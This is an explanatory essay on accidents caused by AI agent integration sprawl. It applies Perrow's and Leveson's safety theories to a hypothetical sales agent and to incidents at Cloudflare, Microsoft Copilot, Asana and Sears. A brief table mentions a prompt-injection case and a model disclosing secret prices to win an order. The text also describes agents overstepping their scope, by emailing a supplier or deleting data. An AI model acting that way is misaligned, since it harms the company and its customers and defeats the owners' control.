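# AI Harms from Integration Sprawl: Accidents Without an Attacker or a Bad Goal

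## What counts as an integration accident

Businesses use AI agents to answer customers, write and release software, prepare documents and update records. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools (such as programs that search a database or send an email), with little or no human approval of each step. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March that the term has no settled definition, but working definitions are similar. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (2026), a survey of 2,000 technology executives, defines agents as AI systems that can "initiate, coordinate, or execute multi-step actions with limited human intervention".

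An integration accident is harm in which a connection, permission or data flow differed from what its owners believed. It doesn't require an attacker, and it can happen when the model pursues exactly the task it received. For example, somebody may connect an agent to a folder and forget, or give it a password that opens more than the task needs, or two teams may each add a connection that is harmless until the other one exists. Such accidents arise from integration sprawl, the growth of connections between agents, data and tools beyond what any one person or team keeps track of. They differ from the main concerns of the NIST request for comments on agent security that Anthropic was answering. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) describes that request as centered on attacks and on models with misaligned objectives, as opposed to ordinary software defects.

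### From request to action

In a hypothetical example, sales staff at a laboratory equipment company use an agent to prepare renewal offers. An account manager asks the agent to send a clinic an offer for two centrifuges.

The request goes first to the host, the application that surrounds the model. The model cannot open a file or send an email itself. The host gives the model the request and a list of available tools, the model answers with the name of a tool and its inputs, and the host runs that tool and returns the result. Then the model chooses again. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe much the same loop and note that an agent may repeat it several times, fetching more tools and data. In the invented company, the platform team runs the host, picks the model, decides which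 tools appear on the list and sets which actions need a person's approval.

The tools reach other systems through connectors. Under a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each connector is a small program, called a server, that gives the agent one source of data or one set of operations. The host keeps a separate link to every server. The company has three: sales operations wrote the one for the customer database, the data team the one for document search, and the IT department the one for email. MCP's designers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build" and easy to combine, but unable to "see into" one another. This restriction protects confidentiality, but it also means the IT department cannot tell from the email server that the agent sending the mail has just read the document store.

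Document search uses copies of files from the company's shared drive. An ingestion job, an automatic process, copies documents or records into a store that an AI system reads. Every night, the job adds everything in one folder on the drive. The data team chose the folder when it set up the job, but the sales and finance departments decide each day what goes in it. The copies lose the original files' access rules unless somebody built the job to keep them. Engineers call the use of such a store retrieval-augmented generation. Booth and colleagues leave it out of the project their paper proposes, which deals with the identity and permissions of agents.

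Finally, the email server needs credentials. It logs in under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and authenticates with a token, a string that often stays valid for months or years. The token's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits. Here the identity team issued a token that lets the agent send mail from any address in the sales department, although the task needs only one. This breaks the rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task needs. The rule is hard to apply to agents. Booth and colleagues pose it as an open question how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment what an agent will do.

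Many companies never reach that question. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post by two of the concept paper's authors, describes the usual shortcuts: people lend the agent their own login, give it a permanent key, grant it a broad role, or run it on their own machine under their own account. A permanent key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. But anyone who holds the key can use it, and NIST describes a plain API key (a token for a program's interface) as giving broad access with no finer limits. The shortcuts are also the norm. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the most common ways for agents to log in were static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts.

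Five teams control settings for even this small agent, not counting the people who fill the folder. The IBM Institute for Business Value recommends that large companies divide responsibility in a similar way. Platform teams own identity, logging and rollback; compliance staff set the thresholds for review; architects set standard patterns; business teams are responsible for how the agent fits their process; and incident responders maintain the shutdown procedure. No group on that list is assigned to work out what one agent's connections permit in combination, although the institute separately advises companies to keep a single registry of what every agent can access.

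### How sprawl arises

Adding a connection takes little effort. In TechRadar's *Tame your AI gremlins before the chaos becomes permanent*, the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale describes a team that builds an agent to read tickets and propose code changes. Someone lets it call internal tools because that is "just one more step", and the agent can then reach the code repository, the testing pipeline and deployment, using whatever token was easiest to find. The article predicts "integration sprawl" as the successor to the server sprawl that followed cheap virtual machines. The story is a vendor's recollection, not data, but MCP's own rules show how access can build up this way without anyone deciding that it should.

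Support for authorization is optional under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules. When a server that uses it refuses a request because the agent's token lacks a needed permission, the agent's software should ask for a new token that covers both the permissions it requested before and those the server now requires. A token with only the new permissions would break the agent's other work. But the procedure has no step for giving up a permission once the task that needed it is over.

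Permissions outlive whole projects too. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January and found that only 21% had a formal process for retiring an agent. It calls the permissions and credentials left behind "retirement debt". Token Security, which sells protection for agents, funded the survey. The Tailscale executive describes "temporary" keys that have survived three reorganizations, by which time the people who knew what a key was for may well have moved on.

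IBM's explainer on agent sprawl distinguishes it from shadow AI, the use of tools that the employer never authorized. Agents that the IT department approved also add to sprawl if teams deploy them without coordination, so a ban on unapproved tools would not stop sprawl.

*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) has the best recent figures on how many organizations can list their agents. Only 21% kept a registry that was current in real time and another 32% had records that lagged behind, so about half had a list of any kind. A further 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. The alliance surveyed 285 IT and security professionals for Strata Identity, which sells identity management software, according to *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, a news report on Techstrong.ai.

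A sponsor with such a product has a reason to want a low number. Overconfident respondents would raise it. In the survey for Token Security, 68% expressed high confidence in their view of their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but 21% would have to be far off for the true figure to be a majority. A list of agents also leaves out connections. The laboratory supplier could register its sales agent correctly and still have no record of what the ingestion job copies.

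### A test in three questions

Suppose the finance department moves a file of minimum acceptable prices into the sales folder in March so that two managers can comment on it. The ingestion job copies it that night. In April, the agent searches for centrifuge prices while preparing the clinic's offer. It finds the minimum and mentions in its email that the company could go that low. The clinic takes the lower price.

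Three questions decide whether this was an integration accident:

1. Was an attacker necessary?
2. Was a connection, permission or data flow other than its owners believed?
3. Would correcting it have prevented the harm?

The centrifuge offer counts as an integration accident because the answers to the three questions are no, yes and yes. There was no attack. The data team believed that the folder held published price lists, and finance believed that only two managers would read the file. If the job had skipped that file, the agent would have found only the price list. Two sensible decisions combined badly, which is the basic idea behind what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a normal accident.

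If the story were slightly different, the harm could have another cause. In an attack, somebody causes the harm on purpose. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its users or developers intend, whatever its permissions. A competence error is a mistake by a model that has the right data and access.

| Change to the story | Attacker necessary? | Connection other than believed? | Would correction have prevented the harm? | Cause |
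|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | Yes | Integration accident |
| The agent reveals the minimum only because the clinic hid an instruction to do so in an order form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attack |
| Sales gave the agent the minimum prices on purpose and told it to keep them secret; the model reveals them to win the order | No | No | Does not arise | Model fault, possibly misalignment |
| The agent reads the right price list and drops a zero | No | No | Does not arise | Error of competence |
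| The file is in the wrong folder, but the agent took the minimum from a customer record that sales meant it to read | No | Yes | No | Not the misplaced file; look at the model and its instructions |

The hidden instruction works only because of the misplaced file, so a defender would fix this case the same way as the original one. It is still an attack, because the harm would not have happened without the attacker.

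The question about belief is the hardest to answer honestly, because after the harm an owner has a reason to claim surprise. Good evidence predates the harm, such as access requests, design notes and the ticket that set up the job. Where several teams own parts of a connection, one team's mistaken belief is enough if that team relied on it. Harm from a risk that every owner knew about and accepted does not qualify, however reckless the choice was. If the identity team knew that the email token covered the whole department and left it alone, an offer sent from the wrong address results from the team's decision and is not an integration accident. The label does not measure blame, since a careless company that knows its risks can have fewer integration accidents than a careful one with poor records.

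"Correcting" a connection has to mean making it match what its owners believed. If it could mean removing any access, nearly every harm an agent causes would pass the third question, because an agent with no permissions can do very little.

Real cases often have mixed causes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one of them for a quote. The agent overreached by doing more than its task authorized, even though the request was ordinary. The article attributes such behavior to a combination of wide permissions, vague instructions, the agent's chaining of steps and gradual drift from the original aim. It describes investigators asking whether an agent is misbehaving or doing exactly what somebody configured. NIST also warns that agents with broad access may take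 unexpected routes to a goal and cause "unintended damage", such as the deletion of entire datasets. In such cases, both the access and the route contribute to the harm. An event can pass all three questions even if the model's behavior contributed to it. In the centrifuge case, for example, a more careful model might have kept the minimum price out of the email.

### Exposures and harms

From March until the April email, the misplaced centrifuge file was a latent exposure, a faulty connection that could cause harm but, as far as anyone knew, had not. Measuring how common integration accidents are requires counting exposures and harms separately. People find exposures by scanning permissions or reviewing folders, so the count rises with the effort they put in, whereas they learn of harms because something has gone wrong. One exposure may cause no harm for years while another causes a dozen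 bad emails. A single total would also count the centrifuge file twice, once as an exposure and once as a harm.

Published surveys make these cases hard to separate. The Cloud Security Alliance announced in one sentence that 82% of organizations had unknown agents and that 65% had experienced incidents. An unknown agent is a latent exposure only if it can reach something it should not, and it is not in itself an accident. IBM (2026), announcing its survey of technology executives, reported an average of 54 agent incidents per organization in a year, counting any unintended or harmful occurrence that required human correction. Under that definition, the dropped zero, the hidden instruction and the misplaced file would each count as an incident.

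According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the incident definitions in federal security law and in NIST's incident response guide do not suit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. In the centrifuge case, every login was valid and the agent had permission for everything it did.

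## Judging whether a system is prone to accidents

The misplaced price file was easy to diagnose after the clinic received its discount, but judging whether a working system is likely to have such accidents is much harder. The best-known theory for making this judgment is Perrow's, which is based on how a system's parts interact and how much slack there is between them.

### Interactions and coupling

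*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his own theory, contrasts linear with complex interactions. On an assembly line, where interactions are linear, a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant has complex interactions. It may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble can turn up in a place that seems unrelated. Other signs of complexity are feedback loops, controls that serve several purposes, and operators who have to infer the system's state from indirect readings.

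Coupling is tight when the process cannot be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, and a missing part has few substitutes. A university is loosely coupled, since it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. Plotting the two properties against each other gives a chart with four cells.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | A dam: people understand a failure but cannot isolate it | A nuclear plant: failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them |
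| Loose coupling | An assembly line: failures are plain and there is time to fix them | A university: surprises are common, but there is time to deal with them |

Normal accidents belong to the cell that contains the nuclear plant. The laboratory supplier's sales agent does not fit neatly into any one cell. Its interactions are complex, because the ingestion job links the folder finance chose to a customer's inbox and no screen shows the link. Its coupling is loose at first, since the price file sat in the document store for weeks and anyone could have removed it, but becomes tight at the end, when the email left seconds after the agent wrote it. Rating each path from data to action therefore makes more sense than rating the agent or the company as a whole.

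### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. His reconstruction in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) begins with a faulty valve that let water into the wrong system. Then a relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose coolant. The control room's indicator showed the relief valve as closed because it was based only on the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

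Pressure was falling in the core but rising in the pressurizer, a connected vessel. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly. The operators feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, which can damage the plant, so they followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water. This made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted. Perrow counts four failures and thinks the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

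Official investigators put much of the blame on the operators. Perrow argues that their decision became an error only in hindsight. In 1977, operators at a similar plant in Ohio had done the same thing when the same type of valve stuck. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo warning against it, but colleagues disagreed about the danger and the manufacturer never sent out the warning. After Three Mile Island, the manufacturer issued new instructions. They proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the new version was close to the old one.

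Perrow also argues that safeguards can cause accidents, since each adds parts that may interact with the rest of the system. One of the four failures was in a newly installed safety device. The operators had to turn off alarms because so many were sounding, and a supervisor avoided using a backup cooling system because it might leak.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) accept that duplicate parts can create complexity and false confidence, but add that other precautions, such as removing a hazard or separating two parts, make a system simpler. In an agent system, deleting an unused access token removes a connection, while having a second model check the first one's work adds one. The risks of duplication therefore do not prove that safeguards in general do more harm than good.

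### System accidents and component failures

Perrow reserves the term "system accident" for failures that interact in ways that people could not anticipate in design, procedures or training. In a component-failure accident, something breaks or somebody makes a mistake, and the damage follows a path that people already understood. These accidents are far more common and, in Perrow's view, preventable. He excludes even Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger from his theory, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each.

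Much misconfiguration should probably be classed as component failure. When an agent deletes data using a token that permits deletion, as at the software company PocketOS, the wrong permission leads almost directly to the harm. So an integration accident is not always a normal accident. The centrifuge offer is a borderline case because two decisions had to combine, but one conversation between finance and the data team would have revealed the danger.

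Leveson and colleagues note that, under Perrow's definitions, the two categories differ only in whether people could have anticipated the sequence of events. The definitions don't specify how hard people must have tried to anticipate it, so a company that never reviews its connections could call every accident unforeseeable.

### Organizations that avoid accidents

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers asked why some organizations that do hazardous work, such as aircraft carriers and US air traffic control, have so few accidents. In their high-reliability theory, they credit habits such as paying close attention to small failures, distrusting simple explanations and deferring to whoever knows most about the problem.

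High-reliability researchers also propose a way out of a dilemma that Perrow thought insoluble. Tight coupling requires central control, because only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complex interactions require local control, because only the people on the spot can make sense of a strange failure. The researchers argue that an organization can set shared goals and training centrally while leaving decisions to the people on the spot. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

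Leveson and colleagues doubt that these habits would work elsewhere. The researchers chose organizations with good records, so they could not tell whether the habits had produced those records. Those organizations also had stable, well-understood technology and, in peacetime, few goals that competed with safety. A company that gives its agents new tools every month has neither advantage. Giving the sailor that authority works because aborting a landing at sea is nearly always safe. Letting any employee halt an agent could also work if halting it does not leave a job dangerously half done.

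### Latent failures and drift

*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) distinguishes active failures, which do harm at once, from latent failures, which lie dormant until something local triggers them. It cites an industry analysis of 180 events at nuclear plants that identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of these causes, and most began in maintenance or management.

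Reason compared latent failures to germs that live in the body until stress brings on disease, and assumed that an accident becomes more likely as latent failures accumulate. He admitted that the terms were "unacceptably vague" and that the idea would fail if people could recognize latent failures only after an accident. This concern applies only partly to latent exposures, because a scan can find some of them, such as a token with unused permissions, before they do any harm. The misplaced price file is harder to detect, because a scan would also need information about what the data team believed about the folder.

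Some latent failures build up slowly. Jens Rasmussen described systems that migrate toward a state in which a small deviation can cause a disaster. In her study of Challenger, Diane Vaughan found that NASA had come to accept warning signs because earlier flights had returned safely despite them. Scott Snook used the term "practical drift" for the way daily practice moves away from written procedure as people make their work more efficient. The gap may not matter until the parts of the organization suddenly have to work closely together. In Snook's main case, American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq in 1994, in clear weather and after more than 1,000 successful sorties. Keys issued as temporary that still work after three reorganizations are a mild version of the same drift.

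The 1987 ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, which Rasmussen analyzed and Leveson and colleagues retell, is the closest example to integration sprawl. Different people made the decisions about the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could be correct in its own setting, but nobody saw how the decisions would combine.

### Objections to Perrow's concepts

Leveson and colleagues complain that Perrow never defines coupling and describes complexity with a long list of features. He also rates whole industries, although engineers can build loosely and tightly coupled versions of the same kind of plant. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred some ratings from a rough idea of how often each industry had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

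The chart also seems to predict badly. It puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous cell, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Perrow can answer that a normal accident may be inevitable and still rare, but a theory that allows any accident rate is hard to test. The critics also cite chemical plants as a dangerous kind of manufacturing, although Perrow rated manufacturing as linear and loosely coupled. This example is weaker because his chart lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems.

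For agents, the most important objection is that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both confuse reliability with safety. In 1999, the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part had worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and shut down the engines. Perrow's definition of an accident requires a failure that damages the system and disrupts its output, so the centrifuge offer would not count as one. The ingestion job, the search and the email server all worked, and the company kept selling centrifuges.

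### Tracing a failure of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats safety as keeping a system within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. People and programs act as controllers. Each gives instructions, receives feedback and relies on a picture of the system's current state, which Leveson calls a process model. Accidents happen when the controllers together fail to enforce the limits, often because one of their process models is wrong. This account is close to the definition of an integration accident, and it does not require any part to break. It also covers cases where two teams each think a check is the other's job.

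Leveson (2026) observes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most accidents follow a change in the assumptions a design depended on. She proposes that engineers identify those assumptions in advance and watch for signs that they no longer hold.

Her method for investigating accidents is called CAST. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies it to Comair Flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The crew took off from a runway that was too short, believing it was the longer one beside it. Construction had changed the route to the runway, and the crew's chart was out of date. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, but the airline left it out of the flight papers. A single controller, doing two jobs, cleared the takeoff without checking where the plane was. The airport authority thought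 complying with federal guidelines was enough.

Adapted to an AI agent, the method has six steps:

1. State the harm and the limit that the system should have kept. In the centrifuge case, minimum prices must not reach customers.
2. Write down what the data stores, tools and credentials did. Include parts that worked as designed but combined badly.
3. Identify the person, team or program that controlled them directly, and then whoever set its instructions, rules or budget. Add a controller only if it helps to explain a weakness already on the list.
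4. For each controller, record its responsibility, what it did or left undone, what it believed, and why that seemed reasonable at the time.
5. Look for information that never reached the controller who needed it, and for duties that each team assigned to another.
6. Find out when the controls weakened and which change made the old beliefs false.

The method has no obvious stopping point. The Comair analysis goes up to the Federal Aviation Administration, and an investigator who looks high enough in the hierarchy will find a weak control in almost any organization.

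### The Cloudflare outage

On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, made many websites unreachable. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem the same day. The AI involved was a classifier, not an agent, but the accident shows how a change in permissions can cause harm several systems away.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to calculate the score. Every five minutes, a database query generated a new version of this file, which then went out to the whole network.

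At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database permissions so that queries would run under individual accounts instead of a shared one, which would let them set finer limits. The change let users see descriptions of underlying tables that they could already reach indirectly. But the query that generated the feature file listed a table's columns without specifying a database, and it was written on the assumption that the results would include only the default database. After the change, the results also included the underlying database, and the file filled up with duplicates.

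The software on each machine could handle at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Cloudflare says that the number of rows more than doubled, but doesn't explain how it passed 200, which is more than three times the usual number. An older version of the software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots blocked real visitors too.

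The permission change reached the database gradually, so some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one, and the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence. According to the post-mortem, customers saw the first errors at 11:28. Engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

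The outage passes the three-question test for an integration accident. Nobody attacked Cloudflare, the query didn't return what the people who wrote it believed it would, and limiting the query to the default database would have prevented the crash.

In Perrow's terms, several small faults combined: a loosely written query, software that crashed on a large file, and distribution to every machine within minutes. The interaction was complex, since few people would expect a change to a database permission to bring down websites. Coupling was tight, and the engineers were baffled for a time. Safeguards also contributed. The permission change was a security improvement, the limit on features was there to control memory use, and the gradual rollout produced the on-and-off pattern that looked like an attack. Debugging tools used so much processing power that they slowed the network further.

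All this suggests a system accident. But Perrow gives no rule for telling a system accident from a component failure, and a strict reader could call this a component failure because the crash came from an ordinary programming fault and a check on the file's size would have contained the damage.

Leveson's method does not require a decision. The limit to enforce is that a file Cloudflare generates for itself must never stop customers' traffic. The database worked correctly and even returned a more accurate list than before. The trace then goes through each point of control:

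| Point of control | What went wrong | Likely belief | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database permissions | The change altered the answers to existing queries | No program relied on the old answers | Which programs did |
| Feature-file query | It named no database | Only the default database would appear | A warning that the number of rows had jumped |
| File distribution | A bad file went to the whole network | The company's own files were safe | Results from a trial on a few machines |
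| Software on each machine | It crashed on an oversized file | The file would stay well below 200 features | A test with a file above the limit |
| Incident response | Engineers first looked for an attack | The pattern did not fit an internal error | A link between the errors and the new file |

Cloudflare states the belief behind the query and the suspicion of an attack. The rest of the table is inferred from what the company did and what it promised to change.

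The two analyses lead to different repairs. Perrow's suggests slowing or dividing the system, for example by sending each new file to a few machines first. An engineer could have recommended that before the outage without knowing about the query, because a faulty file that reaches every machine within minutes is dangerous whatever the fault. Leveson's method takes longer and needs facts from inside the company, but it identifies the mistaken beliefs and who could have corrected them.

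It also shows a gap in the four repairs Cloudflare listed. The company would check its own configuration files as strictly as customers' input, add switches for turning features off, stop error reports from overwhelming its machines, and review how other parts of the software handle errors. All four limit the damage once something has gone wrong, but none would help an engineer find out which programs depend on a permission before changing it.

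### Predictions for AI agents

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned Perrow's theory into a checklist for AI systems. For each thing the AI can affect, a reviewer rates coupling and complexity and estimates the worst damage a hostile person in control could do. The reviewer also judges whether people could step in before an accident, based on how soon an output takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how often somebody checks it, and how easily they could correct a fault. The sales agent's email tool would do badly because an offer goes out in seconds, nobody reads it first, and the company cannot take it back once the clinic has seen it.

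The scores are rough, since Williams and Yampolskiy use a scale of one to five but warn that fine distinctions in coupling are likely to be arbitrary. The delay before an action takes effect is more useful because engineers can measure it. Williams and Yampolskiy also found some malicious intent in only eight of the 92 AI incidents in a public database. This is consistent with most AI accidents needing no attacker, but it does not show how many came from faulty connections, and the data predate today's agents.

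*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) argues that a normal accident involving AI will eventually happen because AI systems are growing more complex and interacting more with each other. The prediction can't be refuted because it gives no date or rate.

The theories do suggest some predictions that could turn out to be false. If coupling matters, then among agents with similar access, those that act immediately should cause more harm per latent exposure than those that must wait an hour or get approval. If complexity matters, doubling an agent's connections should more than double the accidents that require two of them. An agent with *n* connections has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten connections make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Most pairs are harmless, so accidents need not follow the formula. Reason's account implies that teams with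 more latent exposures will later have more accidents. Leveson's implies that accidents should cluster after changes and where two teams' responsibilities meet.

To avoid Perrow's circularity, a fair test would have reviewers rate each agent from its design before they learn which agents have caused harm. Such a test is possible. Perrow cites a study of petrochemical plants that measured coupling and complexity and, he reports, supported his theory.

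These predictions concern how often accidents happen. Whether an accident could be catastrophic depends on what the agents control and how far a failure can spread. Perrow took some comfort from the year-2000 computer bug, when many systems failed but the failures stayed isolated because the systems were less tightly coupled to each other than people had feared. Agents at separate companies may be just as isolated, except where they rely on the same provider, as Cloudflare's customers did.

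If Perrow is right, most agent accidents will be simple component failures. Finding that nearly all of them were caused by one wrong setting would therefore not refute his theory, though it would make the theory much less useful for explaining what goes wrong with agents. It would be stronger evidence against his theory if the share of accidents with several interacting causes stayed flat while companies kept adding connections.

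## Checking what data flows in

The centrifuge offer went wrong because the agent could read a file that nobody meant it to use. To find such faults, an auditor has to trace documents from where they are stored to the agent's answer. The copy an agent reads may be out of date, have different access rights from the original, or remain after the original is deleted.

### From the shared drive to the answer

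First, a program called a crawler goes through a drive, mailbox or website to find the documents. It usually logs in under a service account that can open everything, because it has to collect material for every user. The ingestion job then copies the text of each document. A well-built job also copies the list of people who may read the document and any sensitivity label, such as "Confidential". Another program splits long documents into passages, and each passage needs the access list and label of the document it came from.

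The passages go into an index. In many systems, a model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the system converts it the same way, retrieves the closest passages and drops any that the person is not allowed to read. The host adds the rest to the input of the model that writes the answer. The filtering has to happen before then because that model generally cannot determine from a passage who is allowed to read it.

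| Fault | Where it enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The job copies access rights once and never refreshes them | Copying | People who have lost access to a file can still get its contents from the agent |
| Deletions do not reach the index | Crawling or indexing | The agent answers from a document that no longer exists |
| The job's owner has left | Any step | The job stops, or goes on copying a folder whose use has changed, and nobody gets the warning |
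| A cache, a copy stored for speed, outlives its source | Indexing | Material that its owner withdrew stays available |
| A filter skips one folder | Retrieval | The agent uses documents that a rule should have kept out |

Some systems check rights at the source each time somebody asks a question. This prevents the first fault but not the last.

### The Copilot confidential-mail fault

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* (Bertram, 2026) explains that each prompt runs with the rights of the person who typed it. Copilot can therefore summarize a document only if that person could open it. Many companies also want to keep some material away from AI even when the person asking is allowed to read it. To do this, they write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, in this case a rule that excludes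 anything with a certain label from Copilot's answers.

In early 2026, that exclusion failed for the Sent Items and Drafts mail folders. On February 3, Microsoft issued a service alert, CW1226324, about Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages". Its engineers identified a "code issue" and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the fault, according to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*.

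A week later, Microsoft dated the problem to January 21. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives this as the date of the first customer reports, but The Stack found it unclear whether the date marked those reports or an update that broke the filter. Either way, the fault lasted at least 13 days before the alert. TechInformed reported that, as of February 20, Microsoft said the fix had reached most affected environments, so some were still waiting 17 days after engineers wrote it.

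Microsoft gave few details about the cause. In its notice, it blamed a code issue that let Copilot pick up labeled items in the two folders. A spokesperson told ITPro that a "configuration update" had gone out to customers (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). Both statements can be true, since a settings change can work around faulty code. Microsoft did not identify the code in either statement or say whether the filter had ever worked for those folders.

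The number of customers and emails affected is also unknown. TechInformed found no count in public copies of the incident feed. The fault did not affect inboxes, but Turner notes in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that Copilot may have been able to read whole threads in the two folders, including messages the user had received.

Nobody has shown that the fault harmed anyone. Microsoft said the fault gave no one access to information they weren't already authorized to see. The National Health Service in England said no patient information had been exposed and drafts remained visible only to their creators, according to UNB's *Microsoft admits Copilot error exposed some confidential emails*. But Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed trust boundaries inside organizations. An employee could, for instance,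 have pasted a summary into a document without realizing it came from confidential mail.

Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact". That may be true of the settings, but Copilot was not applying them. An administrator who opened the policy page during those weeks would have found the correct rule switched on, so only a trial could reveal the fault. Tony Redmond, who is responsible for the Microsoft 365 for IT Pros guidebooks, ran a simple trial after the fix had arrived. He sent a message labeled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents, which confirmed the repair. Redmond thought Microsoft should have tried something similar before release, since confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items.

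The cause fits an integration accident on the three-question test. There was no attacker, customers believed their rule covered all their mail, and a rule that covered all of it would have kept the messages out of Copilot's answers. It is less clear whether there was harm. Copilot used material it should not have used, so this was more than a latent exposure, but the only established damage is the breach of the customers' own rules.

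The repair leaves other gaps. Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, points out that, according to Microsoft's documentation, labels exclude content from Copilot in some applications but not others. A label may do nothing if no rule refers to it, and Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check both the rule and the usage rights that the label grants. Newer products may need their own filters. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft expects to release one in January 2027 that will keep sensitive but unlabeled material out of answers from Cowork, a more recent agent.

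### Cached code, Asana and Sears

In February 2025, the security company Lasso reported that Copilot could still reveal code from GitHub repositories that their owners had deleted or made private. Lasso's staff had found one of the company's own private repositories this way. They then searched the cache of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, for repositories that had been public at any time in 2024 but no longer were. They found 20,580 repositories from 16,290 organizations, with more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets, according to the copy of their findings in the AI Incident Database.

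Learn Prompting's *Microsoft AI Copilot Exposing Code from Private GitHub Repositories* explains that Microsoft had stopped people from opening Bing's cached pages but left the data in place, where Copilot could still use it. A repository owner who checked with a web search would have found nothing and concluded that the code was gone.

Lasso (2025) measured exposure and did not show that anyone used the code or keys to cause harm. Lasso also sells protection for AI systems, so it had an interest in reporting a large total. The repositories had all once been public, and anyone could have copied them then. Clearing the cache would therefore not make an exposed key safe, so its owner should replace it.

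On May 1, 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server that let customers connect AI applications to their projects. On June 4, it discovered a bug that could have let users of the server see other organizations' data. SANS's *NewsBites* reported that the server was offline from June 5 to 17 and that Asana reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), Asana estimated that the bug had affected about 1,000 customers, and the data at risk included tasks, comments and uploaded files.

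There was no outside attack, and Asana wrote only that the bug "could have potentially exposed" information. This does not show that one customer read another's files or that anyone suffered a loss. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* concluded that the platform had leaked data for a month, which assumes the bug was there from launch. Lyons, a reporter for The Register, noted that Asana's incident report gives no details of the coding error. The case still passes the questions about belief and correction, since customers would have expected the server to keep their accounts separate. But they could hardly have found the fault by reviewing their own permissions, because it was in Asana's code.

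In March 2026, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler described three unencrypted databases that anyone with a web browser could open without a password. They held about 3.7 million files produced by an AI assistant that handled calls and chats for Sears Home Services, a repair business. *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs* (Fowler, 2026) reports about 2.1 million text files of scheduling chats and 1.4 million call recordings with transcripts. The files contained names, addresses and phone numbers. Some recordings ran for up to four hours because customers had not hung up, and they captured conversations unrelated to repairs.

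Fowler told the parent company, and somebody closed off access by the next day. It is not known who managed the databases, how long they had been open, or whether anyone else had accessed them. Fowler found no misuse. SC Media reported the same figures, but its coverage relies on Fowler's analysis and doesn't independently confirm them.

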